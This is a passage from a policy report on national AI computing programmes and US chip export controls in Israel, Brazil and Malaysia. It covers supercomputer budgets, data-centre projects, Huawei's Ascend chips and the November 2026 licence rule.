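Before the rule took effect, CTech noted that President-elect Trump could block it or move Israel to the first tier. In May 2025 his administration dropped the rule for every country, so Israel avoided the restrictions without moving to the first tier. Yudilevich presumed that pressure from American companies had played a part, but thought Trump's upcoming visit to Saudi Arabia and the UAE was a more plausible reason for the timing. Both explanations are speculative, and neither attributes the decision to Israeli diplomacy. The better-documented Israeli lobbying in Washington dates from 2026 and concerned access to models and joint projects.

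### The national supercomputer

In May 2025 the Israel Innovation Authority, the state agency that funds industrial research, chose the cloud company Nebius to build a national supercomputer. Nebius is based in Amsterdam and has an Israeli-led management team. The authority's *Nebius selected to establish Israel's national supercomputer* (2025) put the investment at more than 500 million shekels (about $140 million), of which the government would pay 160 million. It put the capacity at about 16,000 petaflops (one petaflop is a million billion operations a second).

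The data centre, in Modi'in, holds 4,000 Nvidia processors and draws 8 megawatts. The Jerusalem Post reports that the chips cost about $300 million and construction an estimated $80 million, together more than twice the minimum announced in May. Only a quarter of the site is for the national supercomputer, so the public programme has 1,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, equal to about 2,300 H100s. The 16,000 petaflops figure therefore describes roughly the whole site.

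The machine was running by January 2026, when the authority opened applications. According to the Israel Innovation Authority's *Access to National Supercomputer is Open* (2026), technology companies will get 70 per cent of the capacity, for training models, and research groups 30 per cent. Both can rent chips at a discount for one to six months, with a minimum of 16 chips for a company and 8 for an academic group. Many users share the 1,000 chips, but if one team could use them all, the first stage of training a model like Kimi K2 would take five or six weeks, compared with about three weeks on the 4,000 H100s in the Indian example.

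The AI Diffusion Rule would not have prevented any of this. Even the whole Modi'in site would have used less than a fifth of Israel's cap.

### The AI directorate and its plans

In September 2025 the government created a national AI body in the Prime Minister's Office, with 120 million shekels ($35.9 million) for 2025 and 2026, according to Xinhua's *Israel launches national AI council to boost innovation, security* (2025). Its head, Erez Askal, is a reserve brigadier general who used to command the army's visual intelligence unit. CTech's *Netanyahu’s office takes direct control of Israel’s AI policy* reports that the office appointed him without a competitive tender. His background fits Chatham House's description of Israel's approach to sovereign AI as "highly securitized".

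The plans far exceeded the starting budget. Jacob Nagel, another reserve brigadier general, had proposed spending 25 billion shekels over five years, including 18 billion on a supercomputer with 60,000 Nvidia chips. On 16 June 2026 the cabinet approved a national programme that, according to The Jerusalem Post, commits Israel to about 100,000 chips.

Globes' *Israel AI Directorate unveils modest national plan*, from August 2026, describes a plan scaled back after the Finance Ministry reviewed its cost. At $135,000 each, 100,000 of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin processors would cost $13.5 billion. The directorate's 2026 budget is 3 billion shekels, or about $900 million at the September 2025 exchange rate, and the directorate has published no breakdown. Officials now seem willing to buy a few thousand more chips for the government and universities and to encourage private companies to buy the rest.

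| Computing plan | Chips | Position in August 2026 |
|---|---:|---|
| National supercomputer | 1,000 | Running since January |
| Further state purchase | 3,000–6,000 | Under discussion |
| Private purchases for industry | Up to 60,000 | Depends on private investors |
| Nagel's proposal | 60,000 | Not funded |
| Directorate's target | 100,000 | No budget published |

Private investors face a different obstacle, which is connecting data centres to the electricity grid. In the summer of 2026 Israel's electricity regulator stopped approving these connections for four months while it reconsidered its policy. Globes reports that CoreWeave, an American cloud company, had wanted to enter the market but decided against it. Askal's directorate is confident that Israel can supply 2 gigawatts, enough for most of the demand, and is helping to write new criteria for approvals. Israel has little spare land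 or energy for data centres, so even with unrestricted access to chips it would struggle to use them on the scale that the Gulf states plan.

The government is considering putting the next state supercomputer abroad, where it could build more quickly. Critics told Globes that this would make a critical resource dependent on another country. The host government could cut off access, and Israel would also need whatever American permission was required for exports to that country. The directorate has also asked for proposals for an Israeli language model, which it wants as protection against a foreign decision to deny Israeli institutions access. The model would be of limited use in an emergency if it ran on computers outside Israel's control.

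Israel previously spent millions of shekels on such a project, a Hebrew model, and abandoned it after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022. Globes counts the current programme as the fourth national AI plan in seven years. The government provided none of the 10 billion shekels recommended in the first plan and eventually provided about 1 billion of the 5 billion recommended in the second.

### Nvidia in Israel

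Nvidia's large presence in Israel dates from 2020, when it bought the Israeli company Mellanox for about $7 billion. Mellanox made the cables, switches and network processors that carry data between servers. Processors exchange results during training, so a slow network leaves expensive processors idle. Nvidia still develops much of this hardware in Israel, along with parts of its processors.

Nvidia has kept expanding in Israel. It was already planning a research data centre in the north of the country, at a cost of about $500 million, when the AI Diffusion Rule appeared in January 2025. In December 2025 it chose the northern town of Kiryat Tivon for a campus that will hold up to 10,000 employees, about twice its Israeli workforce at the time. The first staff are due to move in around 2031. These projects bring skilled jobs and some of the newest chips to Israel, but Nvidia decides who uses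 the chips.

### The agreements of January 2026

Israel joined Pax Silica in December 2025 and signed a bilateral partnership with the United States on 16 January 2026. In the *Joint Statement of the United States and Israel* (2026), reproduced by the Jewish Virtual Library, the two governments say they intend to work together on AI, semiconductors, robotics, space, materials and energy, and to protect sensitive research. A joint economic committee will direct the work. The statement creates no legal obligations, commits no money, specifies no quantity of chips and includes no promise of access to American models.

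An accompanying memorandum, also non-binding, is more concrete. Globes' *US tech park in Negev may have nuclear power plant* reports that Israel would lease 16,000 dunams (16 square kilometres) in the south to the United States for 99 years. American and Israeli companies would develop AI and produce chips there, in a park called Fort Foundry One. The land would stay under Israeli sovereignty, but the United States would run the site and provide most of the investment. Israel would decide on permits within 120 days. Officials also discussed a nuclear power plant under American supervision.

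*America's Best Bet for a Secure AI Base Is Israel's Negev* (Doran and Riboua, May 2026) describes American interest in sites in the Negev desert. The Jerusalem Post reports that the initiative is called Project Spire in Israel and that the base would have the security standards of an American military installation. The project is probably a later version of Fort Foundry One, because both involve a long lease and American use of the land. Like the campus in Abu Dhabi, it would bring computing power into the host country under American management.

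The partnership also suits a change in military relations. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu wants to end American military aid within a decade, and the Israel Ministry of Defense's *U.S. and Israel Move to Redefine Their Defense Partnership* describes talks on replacing it with joint research and production. At the Israeli embassy in Washington in June 2026, Askal said his priorities included protecting AI models from attack and using AI to defend networks. FDD, a think tank that supports closer ties, urged Congress in *Israel’s New AI Directorate Is an Opening for the U.S* (2026) to pass two amendments to the annual defence bill. One would authorise joint military research on AI and quantum technology, and the other would set up a US-Israel AI centre in the United States.

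### Mythos and the June suspension

Israel's government did not yet have Claude Mythos Preview when Yossi Karadi of the National Cyber Directorate spoke to Nextgov in May 2026. "I haven't succeeded in it now, but hopefully I will," he said. His directorate was preparing the country for attacks that used models of this kind, though it could not yet use them for defence. It was warning Israeli executives of a "Vulnerability Storm" that such models would cause, according to Ravia and Hammer (2026), in *Israeli National Cyber Directorate Warns of “Vulnerability Storm” Amid Advanced AI Models*.

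It is unclear whether any Israeli institution joined Project Glasswing when Anthropic expanded it in June. Israelis who work for American members, such as Nvidia and Microsoft, may have used Mythos through their employers. Some Israeli firms also work directly with AI developers. CTech linked the start-up Irregular to hacking incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed after tests of their models, but this does not show that Irregular had access to Mythos for its own use.

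Israeli security firms and their American competitors both lost Fable 5 during the June suspension. After Mythos 5 was partially restored on 26 June, Israeli engineers could use it if they worked at a listed American company, but not if they worked at an Israeli one. No Israeli security firm has publicly attributed lost business to the suspension, which was probably too short for many of them to lose customers.

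Lawyers worried more about the conditions that might come with future access. Barnea Jaffa Lande's *Export Controls for AI Models* warns Israeli companies about "deemed re-export", the American doctrine that giving a foreign employee access to controlled technology can count as exporting it to that person's country. If Washington put export controls on a model, an Israeli company could break American law by letting a Russian citizen in its Tel Aviv office use it. The law firm advises companies to check employees' citizenships, design their software to switch models quickly, and seek contract terms that entitle them to refunds if a government order interrupts service.

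In *The Battle over Access to Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, Lorber (2026) recommends that the state negotiate long-term access with Washington and the developers. She considers complete independence unrealistic and undesirable, but wants Israel to have enough local computing power to run advanced models when necessary. She writes that Israel's defence organisations use dedicated models for sensitive material but increasingly rely on commercial ones for software engineering, simulation and research. A longer suspension could therefore slow weapons development even if no operational system stopped working.

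### China and the limits of leverage

The Gulf states can rent Huawei's servers for ordinary work, but Israel would take a greater risk by doing the same. Washington has intervened in Israel's dealings with China before. In 2000 Israel cancelled the sale of an airborne radar system to Beijing under American pressure, and after a 2005 dispute over drones, it tightened its controls on defence exports. China is also the main buyer of oil from Iran, Israel's principal enemy. If suspicion about China did help put Israel in Tier 2, buying Chinese equipment would weaken its case for better treatment.

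Chinese open-weight models are an easier option for a Tel Aviv start-up, as they are for Indian companies. Barnea Jaffa Lande's advice to prepare open-source alternatives would allow their use. The defence establishment has more reason to avoid them, because any insecure code they write could end up in weapons or intelligence systems.

Israel could not credibly use its part in chip design as leverage over the United States. Nvidia would find its Israeli networking teams hard to replace quickly, but the company is American and owns the designs, and factories outside Israel make the chips. If Israel restricted the engineers' work, Nvidia could move the teams abroad over several years, and Israel would lose the jobs and endanger its supply of American weapons.

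Nvidia's Israeli operations did not keep the country out of Tier 2, and Israelis received no special treatment in June 2026. The operations make Israel a more valuable partner, since Nvidia has its own reasons to oppose restrictions there, and they help explain American interest in the Negev. But that value can also draw capacity out of Israeli control. In August 2026 Globes reported that Anthropic was close to acquiring Decart, the country's most promising AI start-up, in a very large deal. The acquisition would leave one fewer local company able to build the independent model that the directorate wants.

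## Brazil: a public AI plan, Chinese suppliers and a new licence requirement

Brazil buys technology from both the United States and China and has avoided choosing between them. It helped found BRICS, a group of large developing economies that includes China, and the United States designated it a major non-NATO ally in 2019. Brazilian companies could import advanced AI chips without an American licence until 19 November 2026, when a US rule issued three days earlier took effect. In the rule, the US government singled out Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries as likely routes for chips to reach China. By then, President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's government was more than two years into a national AI plan that depended on those chips.

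### The Brazilian AI Plan

The science ministry presented the plan to Lula in July 2024. *Final Version* (2025), a notice from the national laboratory for scientific computing (LNCC), gives the plan's total as 23 billion reais through 2028, or about $4 billion at the 2024 exchange rate. *Plano Brasileiro de Inteligência Artificial*, by Valadares, a director at the science ministry, divides the total by source.

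| Source of money, 2024–2028 | Billion reais |
|---|---:|
| Loans, mainly from the state lenders Finep and BNDES | 12.72 |
| Grants from the national science fund | 5.57 |
| Federal budget | 2.90 |
| Private companies | 1.06 |
| State-owned companies | 0.43 |
| Other | 0.36 |

More than half of the money comes as loans. The federal budget line is a projection that the government must confirm each year. The largest item, 9.1 billion reais for AI projects under the government's industrial policy, includes no grants from the science fund.

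The plan allocates 5.79 billion reais to infrastructure and development, including 3 billion for computing infrastructure, 1.4 billion for data and software, 873 million for research and 500 million for renewable energy and sustainability. The main promises are a supercomputer among the five most powerful in the world and "world-class" language models in Portuguese.

The plan also has 31 smaller projects meant to show quick results. The agriculture ministry has 85 million reais for a service, including a chatbot, intended to advise 1.5 million farmers. Other projects are ordinary software purchases. The plan aims for technological sovereignty, but it includes 1.8 million reais for Caixa Econômica Federal, a state bank, to buy GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant from Microsoft.

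### What the government has built

These totals are a poor guide to what Brazil has received. *Plano de Trabalho* (2025), the Brazilian Senate's evaluation of AI policy, warns that the plan's success depends on the state's ability to turn guidelines into measurable results. It also finds that the 2021 strategy behind the plan lacked a consolidated set of baseline indicators, which makes progress hard to measure.

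The supercomputer is the clearest case of delay. Queiroz (2026), in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil por suspeita de desvio*, puts its budget at about 1 billion reais and treats the choice of processors as still open in November 2026. Chips for Israel's Modi'in data centre cost about $75,000 each, and at that price a billion reais would buy about 2,400. In November 2025 the fifth-fastest machine on the TOP500, the standard ranking of supercomputers, was a Microsoft system with 14,400 H100s. The ranking measures speed in 64-bit arithmetic, at which the newer B200 is slower than the H100. Brazil's machine would probably miss the top five even if the ministry spent all 3 billion reais for computing infrastructure on chips. LNCC has meanwhile enlarged its older supercomputer, Santos Dumont, with money from the state oil company Petrobras.

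The state-run cloud is further along. Two federal technology companies, Serpro and Dataprev, offer ministries computing services from their own data centres, which keeps tax and pension records in Brazil under Brazilian management. Much of the technology comes from foreign cloud companies, including American firms and Huawei. The government has physical control of its data, but a supplier could still stop sending updates or replacement parts.

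The original proposal, *IA para o Bem de Todos* (2024), argued that training Portuguese-language models on Brazilian data would strengthen sovereignty. Maritaca AI, a private company in Campinas, had already made its first Sabiá models in 2023 by further training existing models, including Meta's LLaMA, on Portuguese text. This costs far less than training from scratch, and nobody can withdraw the resulting models. But the quality of the next version depends partly on which models foreign companies choose to publish.

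### Tax relief and the data centre at Pecém

Brazil generates almost 90% of its electricity from renewable sources. Wind and solar farms in the northeast often have to switch off because power lines cannot carry all their output to southern cities, and nearby data centres could use the surplus. But taxes make imported servers expensive. In September 2025 Lula introduced a special tax regime, Redata, through a provisional measure. This type of decree takes effect immediately but expires unless Congress confirms it.

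Redata suspended federal taxes on data-centre equipment, including import duty where Brazil made no equivalent. In return, operators had to use clean energy, invest 2 per cent of their equipment spending in Brazilian research and offer at least 10 per cent of their capacity to the domestic market. The percentages were lower in poorer regions. Operators could sell the domestic share at commercial prices, so the condition did not give universities or ministries their own computing power. The measure expired in February 2026, before the Senate voted on a bill to replace it, though Queiroz described Redata in November as an incentive for private data centres.

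The best-known project uses a different tax break. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, is the customer for a data centre at the port of Pecém in Ceará, near the submarine cables that land at Fortaleza. The site is in an export processing zone, where companies avoid many taxes on equipment if they sell their output abroad. TikTok announced in December 2025 that the investment would exceed 200 billion reais, nearly nine times the size of the national plan, and that operations would start in 2027.

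Casa dos Ventos, a Brazilian wind-power company, is developing the site with Omnia, a data-centre operator owned by the investment firm Patria. ByteDance is to provide the servers and use them for its own services. Brazilian companies will not be able to rent them, and the announced terms reserve no capacity for Brazil. Redata's domestic share does not apply because the project gets its tax relief from the export zone. Ceará gains construction work, a large buyer for its wind power and some permanent jobs. The Anacé, an Indigenous people who live near the port, oppose the project because of its effects on their land and water.

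The first phase has a planned capacity of 200 megawatts, the same as that of the buildings G42's partners finished in Abu Dhabi. Not all of it will power AI chips, because TikTok also needs many ordinary servers to store and send video.

### Chinese suppliers and their limits

Huawei has sold telecommunications equipment in Brazil since the late 1990s and supplied much of the country's mobile network. Despite American pressure, Brazil let phone companies use Huawei equipment for 5G and excluded it only from a separate federal government network. Huawei and Tencent sell cloud services from data centres in São Paulo, and Alibaba announced in September 2025 that it would open its first Brazilian data centre.

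Research cooperation is at an earlier stage. Brazilian and Chinese institutes have agreed to set up a joint laboratory on AI and machinery for small farms in the dry northeast. Valadares lists high-performance AI processors that Brazil would develop with Spain and China. However, Ceitec, Brazil's state chip company, has mostly made simple chips for uses such as animal tags, and has nothing close to a processor for training large models.

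Chinese open-weight models are the easiest part of this hedge to use. A Brazilian company can run a model from DeepSeek or Alibaba on its own servers. It then has the same protection against withdrawal as an Indian company doing so, and the same doubts about security.

Replacing American chips with Chinese ones is much harder. Huawei's Ascend processors are the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's, but Chinese developers want more of them than Huawei can make. In May 2025 the US government warned that using Ascend chips anywhere could violate American export law, because Huawei had probably made them with American technology and without a licence. Chinese cloud companies in São Paulo also need an American licence for Nvidia's best chips, as those in the Gulf do. Brazil can therefore turn to China for networks, ordinary cloud services and models, but it still needs the United States for large-scale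 training.

### The trade dispute with Washington

Relations with the United States worsened in July 2025, when President Trump announced a 50 per cent tariff on Brazilian goods. The United States sells more goods to Brazil than it buys, so its usual complaint about trade deficits did not apply. In a letter to Lula, Trump objected to court orders against American social media companies and to the prosecution of former president Jair Bolsonaro, whom Brazil's Supreme Court later convicted of plotting a coup. The US Trade Representative opened an investigation into Brazilian trade practices, including the treatment of digital services and Pix, the central bank's instant payment system.

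Washington exempted many products from the tariff from the start and exempted more, including coffee and beef, in November 2025. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law used to impose the tariff did not authorise tariffs. But the disagreement over technology companies continued, and when the chip rule appeared in November 2026, Brazil's lower house was preparing to vote on a bill to regulate the largest ones.

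### Why Washington listed Brazil

Brazil is the only Latin American country on the new list (Lucas, 2026, *Brasil é único país latino-americano em lista dos EUA de risco*). The Commerce Department gives the risk of diversion as its reason for listing all five countries. Queiroz calls Brazil's listing preventive, noting that the department names no Brazilian company and presents no evidence of particular chips leaving Brazil for China.

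The events just before the rule concerned countries other than Brazil. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, links the rule's timing to reports about Megaspeed, a company that made $12 billion in deals for Nvidia chips, some of which may have gone to China. Johnson does not link Megaspeed to Brazil.

Brazilian commentators have offered two explanations. In *Batalha da IA coloca Brasil na mira de Trump* (2026), Galão reports that the economist Igor Lucena attributes the listing to American anger over Brazil's regulation of technology companies and its government's criticism of Washington. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) gives the Pecém project as the most likely reason. Souza, in *Data center no Brasil*, also cites ByteDance's data centre to explain the rule, and thinks the rule is aimed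 at the computing power Brazil wants to sell abroad.

The Pecém data centre fits the text of the rule better than anger over technology regulation does. C-Level Folha's *EUA incluem Brasil em lista de países com restrições para comprar chips* (2026) reported that the rule's stated aim is to stop Chinese companies from training models on advanced chips. ByteDance has also announced large data-centre investments in Thailand and Malaysia, which are both on the list. Anger over regulation would not explain why Washington listed Singapore, one of its closest partners in Southeast Asia, though it could have made officials less willing to exempt Brazil.

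ByteDance already needed an American licence to install advanced chips in Brazil. The new rule also covers other companies that buy the chips and let ByteDance use them, so it would matter at Pecém if Omnia owned some of the AI servers. The exemption for commercial recommender systems might cover the software that chooses TikTok videos, but not the training of ByteDance's general-purpose models. The threshold for such training is about 760 H100s, which would draw around 1 megawatt, or about 0.5 per cent of the first phase's capacity.

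### Reactions and exposed projects

Lula's government began by assessing the effect on Brazil, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026). Johnson reports that companies with pending or continuing sales have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain licences.

Foreign analysts concentrated on the burden on data centres. Neil Shah of the research firm Counterpoint told Reuters that the regulatory burden had moved from chipmakers to cloud providers. He expected operators in Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia to face strict requirements to know what their customers were computing. Charu Chanana, a strategist at the brokerage Saxo, said that access to technology and exposure to regulation would increasingly determine which companies profited from AI.

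Lucena was the most pessimistic, telling Galão that the rule could be among the harshest sanctions the United States had ever imposed on Brazil and that, without the best chips, the country could develop only AI of low and medium complexity. His prediction about AI development would hold if Washington refused most applications. All these comments date from 16 to 19 November, before the bureau could have decided any application under the new requirement. Brazilian developers can still rent advanced chips from American cloud companies, and chips already in Brazil keep working.

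| Project | Position in November 2026 | Likely effect of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| National supercomputer | Budget of about 1 billion reais; processors apparently not chosen | American chips would probably need a licence |
| ByteDance at Pecém | Under construction | ByteDance already needed a licence; other owners of advanced chips at the site would now need one too |
| Other Brazilian-owned data centres | Tax relief meant to encourage them | Licence needed for advanced chips, and possible limits on Chinese customers |
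| American-owned data centres | Microsoft and Amazon announced large investments in 2024 | No country-based licence if they file monthly reports |
| State-run cloud | In service | Existing machines unaffected; advanced chips for expansion would need a licence |

Queiroz stresses the unequal treatment of Brazilian and American buyers. The monthly reports must identify the equipment, its computing power and its recipients, but filing them is easier than waiting for a licence that might be refused. A foreign customer choosing between two data centres in São Paulo would have reason to prefer the American-owned one, because its operator can promise a delivery date. Investors could also choose Chile or Mexico, which are not on the list and are trying to attract data centres.

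The supercomputer has no such alternative because it is a project of the Brazilian state, not of an American company. Queiroz notes that the rule makes no exception for public institutions, and he sees a contradiction in a sovereignty policy that depends on chips whose sale another government can restrict.

### Belli's account of sovereignty

That contradiction is less serious if a country can be sovereign without making everything itself. *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness* (Belli, 2026) defines AI sovereignty as a country's capacity to understand, develop and regulate AI systems, and so to keep control over them. Belli, who leads a project on BRICS technology policy at the FGV Law School in Rio de Janeiro, considers self-sufficiency impossible for most states because the industry is so specialised and needs so much capital.

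The framework covers eight "layers": data, software and models, computing power, connectivity, energy, education and research, cybersecurity, and AI safety. A state should build agency, interoperability and openness across all of them. Interoperability means that systems from different suppliers work together, which makes a supplier easier to replace. Belli wants countries to "navigate dependence without denying it exists". He cites critics who consider AI sovereignty an illusion and would rather aim for resilience, the ability to withstand a shock. In practice the two approaches overlap, because a country that can change suppliers will usually withstand the loss of one.

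By that test, Brazil does well in energy and reasonably well in models. A ministry that uses an American model through a simple interface can move to a Chinese or Brazilian one with some loss of quality. Changing cloud suppliers is slower because programmers often build applications around one company's databases and tools. Serpro and Dataprev at least deal with several suppliers. Regulation is unfinished. In December 2024 the Senate passed an AI bill that, according to its own evaluation, would help the state avoid depending too much on suppliers, but a year later the bill was still waiting in the lower house.

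Belli's approach is hardest to apply to computing power. Brazil could buy from Nvidia or AMD, but both need an American licence, and Huawei's chips are scarce and legally risky. Interoperable software would not help much when one government can restrict nearly all the suitable hardware. The approach would still help Brazil spread its risk across existing machines and rented capacity while it waited for a licence.

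*Brasil na mira da guerra dos chips* (Aragon, 2026) argues that Brazil knew its vulnerabilities and built no protection against them. This is too harsh if protection means a domestic substitute for Nvidia, since India has none either, despite a much larger chip programme. It is fairer as a criticism of slow purchasing, because Brazil could import advanced chips without a licence for almost 28 months after the plan's launch. In the same period, Israel chose a supplier for its national supercomputer and had the machine running within eight months. A Brazilian machine bought on that schedule would have needed no US licence, and the November rule would not have stopped it from running.

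## Malaysia: a data-centre host between American and Chinese chips

Malaysia is on the same November 2026 list as Brazil, but it had more to lose. Brazil was still trying to attract large data centres, while Malaysia had already built an industry around them, partly by renting computing power to Chinese companies that could not import the best chips themselves. Malaysia's government wants to keep both American and Chinese customers, and it has come closer than the Gulf states, India, Israel or Brazil to choosing Chinese chips for a national AI project.

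### How Malaysia became a host

Malaysia's data-centre industry grew out of a shortage in Singapore, which stopped approving new data centres in 2019 because they used so much land and electricity. Singapore resumed approvals in 2022 but allowed only a few. Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait, had cheap land and spare generating capacity, and was close enough to serve the same customers.

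Johor had about 10 megawatts (MW) of data-centre capacity in 2021. By mid-2024 the research firm DC Byte counted about 1,600 MW, including sites under construction or planned. In December 2023 Nvidia and the Malaysian conglomerate YTL announced a $4.3 billion AI project there, and in 2024 Microsoft, Google, Oracle and ByteDance announced large investments in Malaysia. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) puts total investment since 2021 at nearly $100 billion.

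*Sudden chill amid a boom* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that Malaysia has 117 data centres with a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 MW. Most of that capacity cannot be running, because all of Peninsular Malaysia used only about 20,000 MW at its 2024 peak. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) describes the 117 as approved projects. Operators may also have reserved electricity years ahead to fix the price. A former manager of one Malaysian project told Mustaffa that the profit from doing so could exceed the penalty for not using the power.

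Most Tier 2 countries would never have reached the AI Diffusion Rule's cap of about 50,000 H100-equivalents. Running and cooling that many H100s takes roughly 80 MW, a twentieth of the capacity DC Byte counted in Johor. The cap applied to chips in Malaysia regardless of who used them, so a server rented to a company in Singapore would have counted against Malaysia's cap. American cloud companies had separate allowances, but Malaysian operators would have had to share the national cap or become validated end users.

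One later deal would have exceeded the cap by itself. In March 2026, w.media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that ByteDance planned to use 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips there for AI research and development. These are equivalent to about 82,000 H100s. Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian company, would buy the chips for ByteDance to use. Aolani was then operating only about $100 million worth of hardware, so most of the chips had yet to arrive.

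### The Huawei announcement of May 2025

In April 2025 Huawei's Malaysian branch agreed with Skyvast, a private Malaysian company, to promote a "sovereign AI cloud" running on Huawei's Ascend chips. On 19 May the deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, launched the project in Kuala Lumpur as the Strategic Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure. Teo said that Malaysia would be the first country to use Ascend servers "at national scale", with 3,000 units by 2026 (Free Malaysia Today, *Malaysia downplays Huawei deal as US aims to curb China AI power*, 2025). The system would also run a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Teo warned that without such projects Malaysians would remain "perpetual consumers of technologies defined by others" (Newswav, *Malaysia launches strategic AI infrastructure with global ambition*).

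According to CRN Asia's *Skyvast's US$160 million AI infrastructure project draws govt clarification*, Skyvast and its partners, Huawei and the Chinese chip-testing company Leadyo, planned to spend $60 million on the 3,000 chips, or $20,000 each. The other $100 million was for cloud infrastructure and a data zone linking the Malaysian town of Cyberjaya with Shanghai.

Teo's speech came at a bad time for Malaysia. A week earlier, the US Commerce Department had issued its warning about Ascend chips, which it first worded as a flat ban and then softened. The Trump administration had also just dropped the AI Diffusion Rule. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, responded to the speech by writing that "the full Chinese stack is here", meaning Chinese chips, software and models sold together. Fortune (2025) reports that Sacks cited the speech to justify repealing the rule.

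Teo's office retracted the remarks about Huawei on 20 May, shortly after Sacks's post, and gave no reason. The next day the Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) said that the project was not part of any national programme and that the government had not developed, supported or managed it. Domino Theory reports that Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim described Malaysia as "fiercely independent" in the rivalry between the United States and China.

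The ministry's account is hard to reconcile with the launch. A deputy minister had presented the system as a national one, and CRN Asia lists the Prime Minister's Office among the system's planned early users, with half of the computing power meant for the public sector. But the government may well have had no contract with Skyvast. Huawei said it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia and that the government had bought none, according to Developing Telecoms' *Malaysia ministry backtracks on use of Huawei GPUs in sovereign AI stack*.

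Only eight chips were reportedly running at the launch, all in a single server, which was poor evidence for Sacks's claim that a full Chinese alternative had arrived. Huawei's denial could still be true if a partner supplied those eight. The other 2,992 apparently never came. In August 2026, Pixel Magazine's *Huawei disputa centros de dados de IA no Egipto e agita Washington* summarised a Bloomberg report that Huawei had spent more than a year failing to sell Ascend chips for data centres in the Gulf and Southeast Asia.

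### A second look at Huawei

Malaysia considered Huawei chips again in 2026, this time for an official government project. The state-linked company Telekom Malaysia manages the 2 billion ringgit ($494 million) programme, which is meant to keep sensitive national data in the country, according to Telecompaper's *Malaysia considers using Huawei chips for USD 494 million national AI project*. In September, Bloomberg reported that officials were leaning towards Huawei's Ascend 910C, which the American warning of May 2025 had named. Stan (2026), in *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning*, notes that nobody had signed an agreement and that no foreign government had openly chosen Chinese AI chips over American ones before.

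At the price in Skyvast's plan, the whole budget would buy about 25,000 chips. The real number would be smaller, since the money must also pay for buildings, networks and staff. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, cites DeepSeek researchers who found that a 910C performs about 60 per cent as well as an H100. At that rate, 25,000 would equal about 15,000 H100s. Even a third of that, about 5,000 H100s, would have twice the computing power of Israel's national supercomputer.

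### How far Chinese chips can replace American ones

The research institute Epoch AI has compared Huawei's newest chips, the Ascend 950 series, with Nvidia's. The table uses Epoch's estimates for 2026. For Huawei, it shows the 950DT, the more powerful version of the Ascend 950, which the company planned to release at the end of the year.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chip compared | Ascend 950DT | B300 |
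| 4-bit operations per second (million billion) | 2 | 13.5 |
| Data moved to and from memory per second (terabytes) | 4 | 8 |
| Approximate price | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| AI chips produced in 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| The same output in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |

On paper, a B300 does almost seven times as much arithmetic as an Ascend 950DT for twice the price. But the two chips offer about the same value for money when memory speed limits performance, as it often does when a model generates an answer. Chinese chips are therefore a better substitute for running models than for training them. Epoch AI expects the arithmetic gap to reach about 17.5 times in 2027.

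Huawei's low output is the greater problem for foreign buyers. Measured in computing power, it is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, mainly because Huawei cannot get enough high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI estimates that half of Huawei's 2026 chips use slower memory instead. Another 430,000 are 910Cs built with foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled before American controls took effect or that smugglers brought in later. The stockpile should run out this year. If Malaysia builds its national system on the 910C, it may be unable to order more later.

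China has little reason to send many of these chips abroad. Its own AI developers are short of computing power and still buy Nvidia chips when they can. The chips are also slow to make. Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend takes about eight months from the start of production to the finished package, compared with about three months for similar chips at TSMC.

Huawei's bid in Egypt suggests what it can offer. *Egypt, the Newest Front in the US-China AI Race* (Adeli, 2026) reports that the company proposed to supply government data centres with 2,008 Ascend chips, including 1,408 of its newest. That is about 0.13 per cent of its estimated output for the year. *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* (Stan, 2026) reports that the US State Department began organising a rival bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft. A credible Chinese offer can therefore be useful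 to a middle power even if the chips never arrive, because it may bring a better American one.

Buyers who switch to Huawei's chips must also move their software, and how hard that is depends on what they want to do. CANN, Huawei's equivalent of Nvidia's CUDA, is years less mature. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, could not complete a training run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. A ministry that only wants to run a finished open-weight model has an easier task, since Huawei has been adapting its chips to the software tools that most developers use. Huawei's goal is for Ascend chips to run every AI model, according to The Irish Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's answer to Nvidia AI chips* (2026).

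Even then, poor software can waste much of a chip's computing power. Epoch AI cites a test in which the same Nvidia system produced 1,920 tokens a second per chip with one program for running models and 9,228 with another. Buyers of Ascend chips need engineers who can find and fix such problems, and few of these engineers work outside China.

Huawei could therefore supply a Malaysian government cloud, but it could not sustain the country's data-centre industry. The 36,000 Nvidia B200s that ByteDance plans to use would alone provide about 9 per cent as much computing power as all the AI chips Huawei was expected to make in 2026. Chinese companies can also get Huawei's Ascend chips at home, and they rent servers in Malaysia largely to use Nvidia chips that they cannot import.

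### Permits and suspected diversion

Malaysia has been a suspected route for smuggled chips since at least February 2025, when Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that had gone on to Malaysia. Prosecutors said the men had misled suppliers about where the servers would end up. On 4 July 2025 Bloomberg reported that the US Commerce Department had drafted a rule restricting AI chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand.

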